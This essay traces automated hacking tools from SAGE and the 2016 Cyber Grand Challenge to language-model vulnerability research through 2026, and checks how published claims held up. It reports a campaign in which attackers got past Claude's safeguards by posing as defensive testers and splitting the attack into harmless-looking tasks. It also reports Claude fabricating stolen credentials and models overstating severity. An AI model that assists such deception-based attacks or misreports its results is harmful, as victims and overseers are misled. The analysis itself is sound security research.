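*SAGE: Whitebox Fuzzing for Security Testing* (2012) reported that SAGE had found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing discovered during the development of Windows 7. That total excludes bugs found by reviewers, static analysers and other kinds of test. However, Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so the bugs it found were ones that the other fuzzers had missed. Microsoft published its first results with SAGE in 2008 and released Windows 7 in 2009, so the tool moved quickly from research to large-scale use.

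SAGE was less successful outside Microsoft. Microsoft offered it to customers in 2016 as part of a cloud service, Project Springfield, which it renamed Security Risk Detection the next year. In 2020 Microsoft replaced the service with OneFuzz, a free framework for running mainly conventional fuzzers, and stopped developing the public version of OneFuzz in 2023.

### Exploits written by machine

Exploiting a flaw automatically is harder than finding one automatically, and researchers began to publish serious attempts at it in 2008. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, David Brumley, Pongsin Poosankam, Dawn Song and Jiang Zheng compared the old and new versions of a program to find the check that a patch had added. They then used a constraint solver to find an input that would fail the check. For example, if a patch made the photo library reject captions longer than 64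 bytes, the solver would produce a picture with a longer caption. The method worked on patches for five Microsoft programs and took minutes.

Brumley and his co-authors warned that an attacker who received a patch early could attack people who did not yet have it, and they urged software companies to change how they distributed updates. The danger from N-days (vulnerabilities that are already publicly known) was real, but an input that fails the check added by a patch may be only a proof of concept rather than a working attack. There is no public record of criminals adopting the system, and companies still release many updates in stages.

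Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University then turned to complete exploits. Its 2011 system, AEG, examined 14 open-source programs and produced 16 exploits that took control of them, including two that used previously unknown flaws. Its successor, Mayhem, could work without source code. In 2012 the group reported that Mayhem had exploited 29 flaws in Linux and Windows programs, including two that nobody had documented.

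In 2013 the group ran a much larger test of Mayhem, on 23,000 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and had about 1,200 crashes to report. Edge (2013), in *Mayhem finds 1200 bugs*, observed that so many reports would overwhelm any Linux distributor, and praised the group for consulting Debian's developers before filing them. Rebert (2013), who helped write Mayhem, agreed in *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security* that most of the bugs had no security implications and probably should not receive CVEs. Mayhem had tested only local inputs, such as files and typed commands, and not network connections. A flaw triggered by local input helps an attacker only if the program has more privileges than its user or opens files from strangers.

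Brumley later described a bigger run, with figures that would fit easily into an AI lab's announcement today. According to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), Mayhem examined 37,391 Debian programs, recorded 2.6 million crashes and traced them to 13,875 new bugs. For 250 of those bugs, it produced an exploit that opened a shell, a prompt from which an attacker can run commands. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

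| Stage | Count | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 2,600,000 | – |
| Distinct bugs | 13,875 | 0.5% |
| Exploits that opened a shell | 250 | 1.8% |

Brumley was by then chief executive of ForAllSecure, which sells Mayhem, and his figures are hard to reconcile. He writes that the run took three years of processor time, or five minutes per program, but three years divided among 37,391 programs is 42 minutes each. Both can be true only if about eight processors worked on each program at once. The two unit costs also imply different totals, of about $3,900 and $5,300. The order of magnitude is still probably right, and $21 is very little for an exploit. No wave of attacks on Debian users followed, because most of the exploits were for programs that an attacker had no reason to take over.

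### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the best-documented test of automated hacking before language models. It announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, attracted more than 100 teams and, according to Reuters (2016), spent $55 million. Each team had to build a machine that would, without human help, find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove the flaws were exploitable and patch them. Seven machines reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, and DARPA gave each one 64 servers.

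The conditions were much easier than those on an ordinary computer. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), an account by the team that came third, explains that the programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had written for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. DECREE had seven of these calls, while Linux has more than 300. A symbolic execution tool needs a model of what each call does, and writing 300 models is slow and tedious. DECREE also had no threads, signals or shared memory, according to the documentation of *cb-multios*, a later collection of the contest's programs. The programs were small and self-contained, and each had at least one flaw that its author had planted.

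In the 2015 qualifying round, a machine could prove a flaw by crashing the target program. In the final, it had to either crash the target with values of its choosing in two of the processor's registers, which stood in for running an attacker's code, or extract four bytes from a page of secret data. On the ladder of claims, the register test corresponds to an exploitable flaw and the data extraction to a working exploit, though a very artificial one. Mechanical Phish, built by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, crashed 42 of the roughly 130 programs in the qualifying round. In the final it exploited 15 of 82, and no competitor exploited more than 11.

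### How an idle machine could have come third

The final lasted 96 rounds. In each round, a machine's score for a program was the product of three numbers, as set out by the organisers Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it by more than 5%. Security was 2 if no opponent successfully attacked the program and 1 if one did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six opponents that the machine successfully attacked through that program. The score was the product of all three, so a machine with full availability that kept its own copy safe and successfully attacked three opponents scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. The highest possible score was 4. The published totals multiply these scores by 100.

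Each round, a machine that did nothing still scored 200 points for every program that nobody attacked and 100 for every program that somebody did. Patching a program made it unavailable for one round while its replacement went into service. If the program was not under attack, patching it therefore lost 200 points and saved 100 in each later round in which an attack would have succeeded, so it broke even only after two such rounds. Price and colleagues report that the competitors proved just 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable, so patching any of the other 62 could only lose points.

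fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, used the contest's published data to calculate what an idle machine would have scored.

| Machine | Points | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| Idle machine (calculated) | 258,500 | 0 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 |
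| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 |

In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a machine with no software on it would have outscored five of the seven finalists and won the $750,000 third prize. The winner, Mayhem, beat that machine's score by 4.5%. Mayhem gained that entire lead in the first 40 rounds, before a failure left it unable to launch new attacks. It then remained idle while its rivals lost points by patching.

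The calculation may overstate the idle machine's score. As fuzyll acknowledges, some attacks might have failed only because every opponent had patched, and those attacks would have worked against a machine that never did. But Shoshitaishvili and colleagues made a similar calculation and also put the idle machine third, with 255,678 points. They found that Mechanical Phish would have won with 271,506 points if it had patched only the programs it had an exploit for. The best machine at exploitation therefore finished third because of its patching strategy, and the ranking was a misleading measure of hacking ability.

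The machines still found, exploited and patched flaws in programs they had never seen, without help, for almost ten hours. In fuzyll's view, the game was well designed, and the idle machine's score reflects how hard the problem was and how incomplete the systems were.

### Mayhem against human teams

DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, compared the contest to the Wright brothers' first flight and said it would speed the day when attackers lost their inherent advantage. His director hoped for eventual use "across the entire information ecosystem", according to the US Department of Defense. The press went further, and ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* (2016) collects the coverage, including a warning in The Register that the machines threatened security researchers' jobs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked whether such contests needed a safety protocol.

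Walker himself made a much more specific forecast. Mayhem was about to play the world's best human teams at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the same city, and Walker said in DARPA's announcement of the winners (2016) that any result except last place would be shocking. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winning team, according to the final scores from Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which ran the game.

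Brumley emphasises that Mayhem was competitive and beat some human teams on two of the three days. The organisers had rebuilt their game to resemble DARPA's so that a machine could take part. If they also kept DARPA's scoring, even an idle team would have collected a large share of the points, and Mayhem's 63% of the winning score would be weak evidence of its skill. Mayhem's small gap to fourteenth place is better evidence, since that team had qualified against strong opposition and also had a chance to act.

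Mechanical Phish took part in a less publicised experiment at the same event. Its builders had qualified as a human team, and they let the machine use their interactions with each program as starting points for its own search. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on human input. This input often let it get deep into programs it could not have explored alone. The arrangement suited the technology of 2016 better than full autonomy did.

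### What became of the machines

The Pentagon bought Mayhem within a year. Bing (2017), in *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used*, reported a seven-figure contract through a unit that buys from technology start-ups. SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* reports a further $45 million contract around 2020, when the Air Force, Navy, Army and the internet company Cloudflare were all using the product. By then Brumley described Mayhem as a way to make human experts more productive, a smaller claim than the contest had inspired. Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon* lists successes, including a flaw in an airliner's software that Mayhem found in minutes and the manufacturer fixed. The commercial version worked only on Linux programs and relied on fuzzing as well as symbolic execution. Even in the contest, fuzzing had found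 67% of Mayhem's bugs, often with help from earlier symbolic execution.

Cyberdyne, the system Trail of Bits built for the contest, took a lot of extra work to use on ordinary software. It had found the second-largest number of bugs in the qualifying round, and another team used it in the final. When Goodman and Dinaburg later wanted to test Linux programs, they found it easier to rebuild the programs for DECREE than to adapt Cyberdyne to Linux. They had to imitate features that DECREE lacked, such as files, track down every component a program depended on, and write entry points by hand, and some programs could not be ported at all.

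Confidence in a clean result from an automated search should depend on how much of the code the search covered. In August 2016 Mozilla paid for an audit of zlib, a compression library used by almost every computer. Cyberdyne, the automated tool used, found no memory errors in the functions it tested, and its makers concluded that such errors were highly unlikely there. They also reported that the tests covered 44% of the lines in the main compression file. In 2022 zlib's maintainers released a fix for a memory error in the compression code that long predated the audited version.

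Other entrants left research tools. To compete, the makers of Mechanical Phish had to improve angr, their free framework for analysing programs, which other laboratories and companies then adopted. Their patching tool, however, worked poorly on large programs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive still offers the contest's programs and scores, which researchers have used to test newer tools. Makowski (2019), who helped to run the contest, said in *Behind CGC* that its tools and data were still contributing to research three years later.

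### Why fuzzing spread and exploit generation did not

| Milestone | Time from demonstration to regular use | Who appears to have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (1990) | 23 years to AFL, 26 to OSS-Fuzz | Mainly defenders |
| SATAN (1995) | Immediate | Both sides, with no clear rise in break-ins |
| Coverity scans (2006) | Under three years | Defenders, by an unknown amount |
| SAGE (2008) | About a year, within Microsoft | Defenders |
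| Exploit generation (2008–2012) | No known wide use by 2020 | Neither side clearly |
| Cyber Grand Challenge (2016) | One year to a first contract, about four to a large one | Defenders in a few organisations |

Simplified test targets do not fully explain why exploit generation spread slowly. The Cyber Grand Challenge used them, but AEG and the Debian runs used ordinary Linux programs. Even on the simplified targets, the best machine exploited only 18% of the programs in the final. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues blame some errors in their own software, Mechanical Phish, and a deeper weakness in their method. Mechanical Phish could exploit four types of crash. A human expert would often use a program's other functions first to arrange its memory so that triggering the flaw had a useful effect. Mechanical Phish could not do this and relied on its fuzzer to find a suitable arrangement by chance.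 Exploit generation was therefore unreliable even before it met the defences of a modern operating system.

The work of fitting a tool to each new program explains more about why some tools spread and others didn't. Fuzzers need this work too, but a project can use the same entry point for years, and Google paid for the machines. Cyberdyne needed both an entry point and a rebuilt program. SAGE used the same demanding technique as the contest machines, yet it spread quickly inside Microsoft, which owned the tool, the code and the computers. SAGE's cloud service had to work on other people's software and did not last. Access also mattered somewhat. Anyone could download AFL, while Mayhem's code was closed, and the Debian mailing list thread *Reporting 1.2K crashes* (2013) shows that its developers considered offering it as a web service. But angr was also free, and it remained mostly a tool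 for specialists.

Organisations also had trouble using what the contest machines produced. Brookings argued that defenders' problems were seldom technological. A company that finds a flaw in a product it has bought usually cannot change the code, so an automatic patch is of little use to it. It must wait for the supplier's patch and may then wait weeks more for permission to install it. OSS-Fuzz avoids this problem by sending its reports to the software's developers.

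Demand for automatic exploit generation was low among both defenders and attackers. Software maintainers, the largest group of legitimate users, can normally repair a memory error from a sanitizer report and don't need an exploit. Attackers had simpler methods, such as the password-recording programs that CERT described in 1995. They were willing to use automation, and the same CERT summary describes intruders attacking NFS with ready-made programs. But one good exploit can work against a very large number of victims. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread to hundreds of thousands of computers with a single exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, two months after Microsoft published a patch. A tool that could write a hundred more exploits would have added little to that attack. Low demand is the hardest explanation to check, because an intelligence service that used automatic exploit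 generation would have kept it secret.

Language models weaken some of these obstacles more than others. An agent that can read documentation can write an entry point, work out how to build an unfamiliar program and plan the steps that arrange its memory. These tasks defeated the machines of 2016 or required human labour. DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software. A sceptic who took Mayhem's last place at DEF CON as evidence of a lasting limit on machines would have been wrong within a decade. But an agent with these abilities does not shorten a company's wait for permission to install a patch or give a criminal who can already buy stolen passwords a reason to want a new exploit.

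## Language-model hacking claims from 2024 to early 2026 and how they held up

Specialists spent years building the contest machines of 2016. In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that a language model with only 91 lines of code around it could exploit flaws in real software. Another five prominent claims had appeared by February 2026. The claims' long-term effects are still unclear, but critics and later tests have shown which parts held up.

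### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

Fang and colleagues collected 15 N-days, mostly in web software, and set up a vulnerable copy of each program. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, web search, a description of each flaw and five attempts to exploit it. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, the 87% reported in the paper's abstract. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, although it correctly identified five. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, so a successful exploit cost $8.80 including the failures, compared with an estimated $25 for a human expert.

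Nine other models and two vulnerability scanners exploited nothing. The scanners are a weak baseline because they could not examine several of the programs and, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, cannot exploit flaws by themselves.

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that GPT-4 might have copied its exploits. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long and all linked from the official database entries. An agent with web search could have found them too. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web search, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. He could not check what the original agent had done because Fang and colleagues had not released their code or the agent's outputs, and offered the prompt only on request.

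Rohlf's objection weakens the headline claim but doesn't explain every success. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws, including at least two for which he had found no public exploit. The experiment showed that GPT-4 could turn public information into working attacks on simple targets, but it could not show how much of the work the model did itself.

Later accounts did not always repeat the caveats along with the number. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the 87% without mentioning web search and calls the two open-source scanners commercial. It also says that a follow-up study exploited "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities". But the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, uses "zero-day" for flaws unknown to the agent, which other people may already know about.

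Stronger evidence for the original claim came two years later, in June 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches by itself. That rate, 44%, is lower than 87%, but Firefox is a much harder target.

### A new kernel flaw among many false reports

In May 2025 Sean Heelan, a vulnerability researcher who also develops tools based on language models, used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes how he first tested o3 on a ksmbd flaw he had already found by hand, in which the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it which type of flaw to look for, and ran the same request 100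 times.

The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and produced 28 false reports. These add up to 102, so perhaps a few runs produced more than one report. Of the 36 reports, 22% were correct. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw three times in 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. Among the other reports, he noticed a similar flaw that was new to him. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. The new flaw received a CVE and a fix, so the discovery was real, but o3 did not write an exploit for it. It also relied on Heelan's expertise to choose the code and recognise the one valuable report.

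One reader objected that the discovery was unsurprising because the new flaw resembled the one in the test, and thought it reckless to believe that a language model understands code. Heelan replied that a model could produce 99% nonsense and still be useful if another tool could filter its output. Teams that combined models with sanitizers the next year showed that this was correct.

### XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard

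XBOW, which sells automated security testing, relied on such filtering. In 2025 its system rose to the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, sometimes for a reward. Waisman (2025) reports in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it then topped the global leaderboard. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW attributed the result to checking each finding with conventional software, and that he told an audience not to trust a language model that reports a flaw.

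XBOW published what became of its nearly 1,060 reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Already reported by somebody else | 208 |
| Noted as information only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

Organisations had ruled on 886 of these and accepted 433 (49%). Duplicates usually describe real flaws too, and counting them raises the share to 72%. XBOW described the findings as fully automated, but its staff reviewed them before submission, as HackerOne's rules required, so both rates measure the system and its reviewers together.

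Sceptics pointed out that the leaderboard ranks points rather than earnings, and that XBOW had sent many reports to programmes that pay nothing and attract less competition. XBOW's account partly supports them, since most of the 303 reports came from programmes of that kind. Waisman's conclusion that the ranking proved AI "can match human-level security research" goes too far, because a system that can test many websites at once can collect points that a slower but more skilled person could not. The ranking shows that the system could find real flaws in live websites at scale. XBOW then turned to testing its customers' software before release.

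### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems searched real open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues report in *SoK* (2026) that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help and that the organisers supplied the entry points. The systems earned points for a proof of concept and more for a patch, but did not have to write exploits.

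Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which made the final results look worse than they were. Its corrected text still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

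Zhang and colleagues, many of whom work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws under easier conditions, and it found 34. The AI systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, so language models made a real difference, but more than half of the flaws could be found without them.

Reliability decided much of the ranking, as it had in 2016. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through. A system that reliably applied only basic methods would have finished in the top three. Many patches stopped a crash without correctly repairing the program. Two systems got less than a third of their patches right, while the winner got 84% right.

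The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 on the day, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste, whose organisation managed the reporting, says in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27. Not all were vulnerabilities. For example, Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect errors when they process files, so its maintainers do not treat such errors as security flaws.

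DARPA's figure of about $152 is the cost per successful task, not per flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's report or a bundle of these. The teams spent a total of $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws DARPA counted. The $5,000 includes patching and duplicate finds by different teams, so a single team might spend less per flaw.

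DARPA's director said that releasing the code would make the systems available to defenders immediately. Seven months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams" because they depended on cloud infrastructure built for the contest. Chin and colleagues were introducing a framework to solve this problem, so they had a reason to stress it.

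By March 2026 the original teams had used their systems to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and had earned $830,000 of a $1.4 million bonus fund, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Woeste writes that one team's system has found 62 vulnerabilities, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori, which came third and now sells its system, had signed fewer than five of them. Some were satisfied with their own staff, and others wanted the tool but could not get permission to use it.

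### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation against real targets, which the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group told Claude it was helping security firms with defensive tests, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. It targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

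Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of data to steal. The percentage depends on what one counts. In the report's two worked examples, Claude works for one to six hours and the human for two to 20 minutes, so the human share of the time is closer to 5% than to the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for human effort. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

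Critics complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account either. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, so that others can look for the same attackers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* that Anthropic's report had none. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack noted that the report named none of the attackers' tools.

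The complaint about evidence is fair, because readers could not confirm the attribution, the number of victims or the share of work done by AI. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it used the report to urge companies to use AI for defence, though it had to admit that its product had helped spies. CyberScoop reports that Beaumont also objected that existing tools could already do what the attackers did. This objection is weaker, because Anthropic claimed that the attackers needed far less human labour, and it had itself described the tools as ordinary.

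Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026 covering dozens of groups, some of which may not be hackers. The report makes this kind of misuse more plausible, but the evidence still comes from Anthropic.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and 500 flaws

In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model standard debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions, and looked mainly for memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm. Claude removed duplicates and ranked the crashes, then people checked every vulnerability. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also reported these human checks.

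One of the three published examples shows how Opus 4.6 could find flaws that fuzzers miss. A library for GIF images relied on a compressed picture always being smaller than the original. The model found that the compression method could occasionally produce a larger one, and built a picture that overflowed the reserved memory. A fuzzer could run every line of the library without producing the sequence of operations that triggers the overflow.

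A reader commenting on Schneier's (2026) blog post, *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*, objected that Anthropic had described only three of the hundreds of flaws, and doubted that anybody could exploit one of the three, which was in software for smart cards. Maintainers had already patched all three, which suggests they thought the flaws worth fixing, but outsiders could not yet judge the rest.

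Better evidence came within a month. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it had fixed in 2025. Anthropic had submitted 112 reports, but the other 90 were not all errors, because Mozilla had asked to see every crash, including those that might not affect security.

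Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 on the experiment, and only two of Opus 4.6's attempts to exploit these flaws succeeded. They concluded that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage, but warned that the gap was unlikely to last long. It lasted about a month, until Mythos Preview did far better in the same experiment in April. Anthropic limited that model's release, warning that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if labs were careless.

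### Twelve claims and their outcomes

The table combines these six claims with the earlier milestones. "Routine" means repeated use of the tool, even if only by its makers, on software that people rely on. The last column includes only attacks publicly linked to the tool or to the same kind of tool.

| Claim | Conditions | True as stated? | Time to routine defensive use | Time to known criminal or state use |
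|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random input crashes at least a quarter of Unix programs (1990) | Real programs, mostly with only the user's privileges | Yes | 23 years | Date unknown |
| SATAN will cause a wave of break-ins (1995) | Public scanner for known flaws | No | Immediate | No clear case |
| Coverity finds thousands of defects in open-source code (2006) | Real source code; not all security flaws | Yes | Under three years | None linked to it |
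| SAGE finds bugs that other fuzzers miss (2008) | Microsoft's own software | Yes | About a year | None linked to it |
| Programs can write exploits (2008–2012) | Known patches and mostly local flaws | Yes | Not by 2020 | None known by 2020 |
| Machines can find, exploit and patch flaws unaided (2016) | Small programs on an artificial operating system | Yes | About four years | None linked to it |
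| GPT-4 autonomously exploits 87% of known flaws (2024) | 15 flaws, descriptions, web search, five attempts | Partly | None known | 17 months, with another model |
| o3 finds a new flaw in the Linux kernel (2025) | An expert chose the code and read the reports | Yes | Under a year, with other tools | None linked to it |
| XBOW's ranking proves it can match human researchers (2025) | Staff reviewed reports; many programmes paid nothing | Partly | Immediate | None linked to it |
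| AI systems find 86% of planted flaws and patch 68% (2025) | Entry points supplied; results of seven systems combined | Yes | Seven months | None linked to it |
| AI does 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign (2025) | Real targets; people approved the main steps | Unsettled | Not applicable | Already in use |
| Opus 4.6 finds over 500 serious flaws (2026) | Mainly memory errors, checked by people | Yes | Immediate | None linked to it |

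Eight of the 12 claims were true as stated, two were partly true, one was false and one is unsettled. The rough base rate for true claims is therefore two in three, or five in six if partly true claims count. The false claim was a prediction by people who feared a tool, not a statement by its builders. Builders usually described their results accurately, and the errors tended to come from what they or others inferred from those results.

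The effects vary more. Leaving out the spying campaign that Anthropic described, seven of the 11 tools or methods reached routine defensive use within three years. Three rows record use by attackers. One is fuzzing, which attackers began using at an unknown date, and the other two both refer to the spying campaign. On this record, forecasters should expect most announced results to be real, but should not treat them as evidence that attacks will soon follow.

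### How far to trust the base rate

The two-in-three rate comes from only twelve cases. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 86%. A thirteenth claim that failed would lower the rate to 62%. Some of the judgements are also debatable. Counting XBOW's claim as true, because XBOW did top the leaderboard, would raise the rate to 75%.

The sample of cases is also biased, because people remember claims that caused alarm or turned out to matter and forget start-ups whose products never worked. A list of every automated hacking claim since 1990 would probably contain more failures. It might also contain more unpublicized successes, because intelligence services do not announce their tools. This secrecy affects the last column most, since investigators often cannot tell which tool found the flaw behind an attack.

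Recent tools may also differ in kind from the older ones. Three of the six older tools reached routine use within three years, compared with four of the five recent ones that defenders could use. General models take less work to adapt to a new program. Opus 4.6 had no custom software for finding flaws, and Heelan used no scaffold, while Cyberdyne's makers had to rebuild each program for an artificial operating system.

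Part of the difference, however, comes from the date from which adoption is measured. XBOW and Anthropic were already searching real software when they announced their results, whereas the older tools mostly began as research. Some integration is also still hard. In DARPA's final, a build of the network analyser Wireshark filled the systems' disks or memory, and the infrastructure companies that Theori approached still had to get permission. A forecaster can reasonably expect faster adoption than before 2020 among software developers and AI companies, and less change among organisations that are slow to approve new tools.

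### Where early sceptics were wrong

Rohlf was largely right about the GPT-4 experiment, but his wider conclusions soon became outdated. In April 2024 he saw little evidence that models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws, and called it a "false narrative" that they were dangerous for cybersecurity and had to be controlled. He limited these claims to the models of the time, but anyone who based policy on them would still have been unprepared for Heelan's discovery 13 months later and Mythos Preview's exploits two years later.

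Doubts about Opus 4.6 lasted even less time. Some readers of the technology forum Hacker News dismissed the 500 flaws as advertising. Willison (2026) quotes a reply from Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, who advised "do not bet against LLMs on this". Ptacek argued that searching for flaws suits language models because it depends on recognisable patterns and gives quick feedback. He also argued that labs rich enough to buy such results had no reason to fake them. This second argument is weaker, because a company can exaggerate without faking anything. Mozilla settled the matter a month later by confirming the Firefox flaws.

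By early 2026 the large number of findings was affecting the organisations that receive them. HackerOne paused some bug bounties, citing the growth of AI-assisted research, according to Forescout, a security vendor. Most of the tools' reports had been wrong, but software could filter out many of the errors, and even a small share of correct reports becomes a large number when a model can search thousands of files. Sceptics who dismissed the tools because of their errors had overlooked both points.

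## Checking for selected results: attempts, false reports and severity

A lab whose model has found thousands of flaws can describe only a few of them, and it will usually choose the most impressive, so the announcement may mislead even if every example is true. The lab can leave out failed attempts, which makes a success look cheap or easy, and false alarms, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. It can also quote the model's own severity ratings, or check some of the model's reports and assume that the rest are just as good. Anthropic's work with Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test case because the company later published many of the missing figures, and outsiders examined them.

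### The price of the runs that failed

The successful run in the OpenBSD search cost under $50, and all thousand runs together cost under $20,000. If the several dozen other findings numbered about 40, each finding cost around $500, but none of the others was as serious as the 27-year-old flaw. $20,000 is a better estimate of the cost of finding a flaw that serious, although it rests on a single success. If only one such search in five found a comparable flaw, the expected cost would be $100,000.

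Anthropic gave fuller figures for a test on known Linux flaws. From a list of 100, Mythos Preview picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of the attempts on those 40 succeeded. Carlini and colleagues then wrote up the two exploits that they thought best showed the model's abilities. Those two alone would not show how many attempts were made, but the other figures give a success rate of over 50% for the flaws the model tried, or over 20% for the original list.

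Failed attempts, which a list of successful exploits leaves out, can also show which defences work. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript builds its objects, so Mozilla froze those templates by default. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that engineers saw in the logs of their own tests that the model had tried this route many times and failed because of the change.

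### How Anthropic projected 3,900 serious flaws

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview on important software before models of similar ability become widely available. About 50 partner organisations search their own code, and Anthropic searches open-source projects. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave these results for more than 1,000 open-source projects:

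| Stage | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | – |
| Findings that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of findings |
| Of these, reports that people assessed | 1,752 | 28% of serious ratings |
| Real flaws | 1,587 | 90.6% of those assessed |
| Flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those assessed |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the assessments. Of the 658 reports that proved wrong, 165 were false and 493 described real flaws that were less serious than Mythos Preview had rated them. Overstated severity was therefore about three times as common as false reports.

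Anthropic then projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws from what the model had already found (6,202 × 1,094 ÷ 1,752 = 3,873). If the firms had assessed a random sample, the margin of error would be only about 100 either way.

However, Anthropic did not say that the sample was random, and its practice suggests otherwise. It gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, and in April Carlini and colleagues wrote that they sent the most severe ones to human reviewers. The reviewers may therefore have seen the strongest reports first. People had not yet assessed 4,450 of the 6,202 reports, so the total depends on *r*, the share of those that would prove serious:

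total = 1,094 + 4,450 × *r*

| Share of unassessed reports that prove serious | Total serious flaws |
|---|---|
| 62.4%, as in the assessed group | 3,873 |
| 50% | 3,319 |
| 31.2%, half the rate in the assessed group | 2,483 |
| 10% | 1,539 |
| None | 1,094 |

The bottom row already shows a large number of serious flaws without any projection. The claim of "thousands" is true only if at least a fifth of the unassessed reports turn out to be serious.

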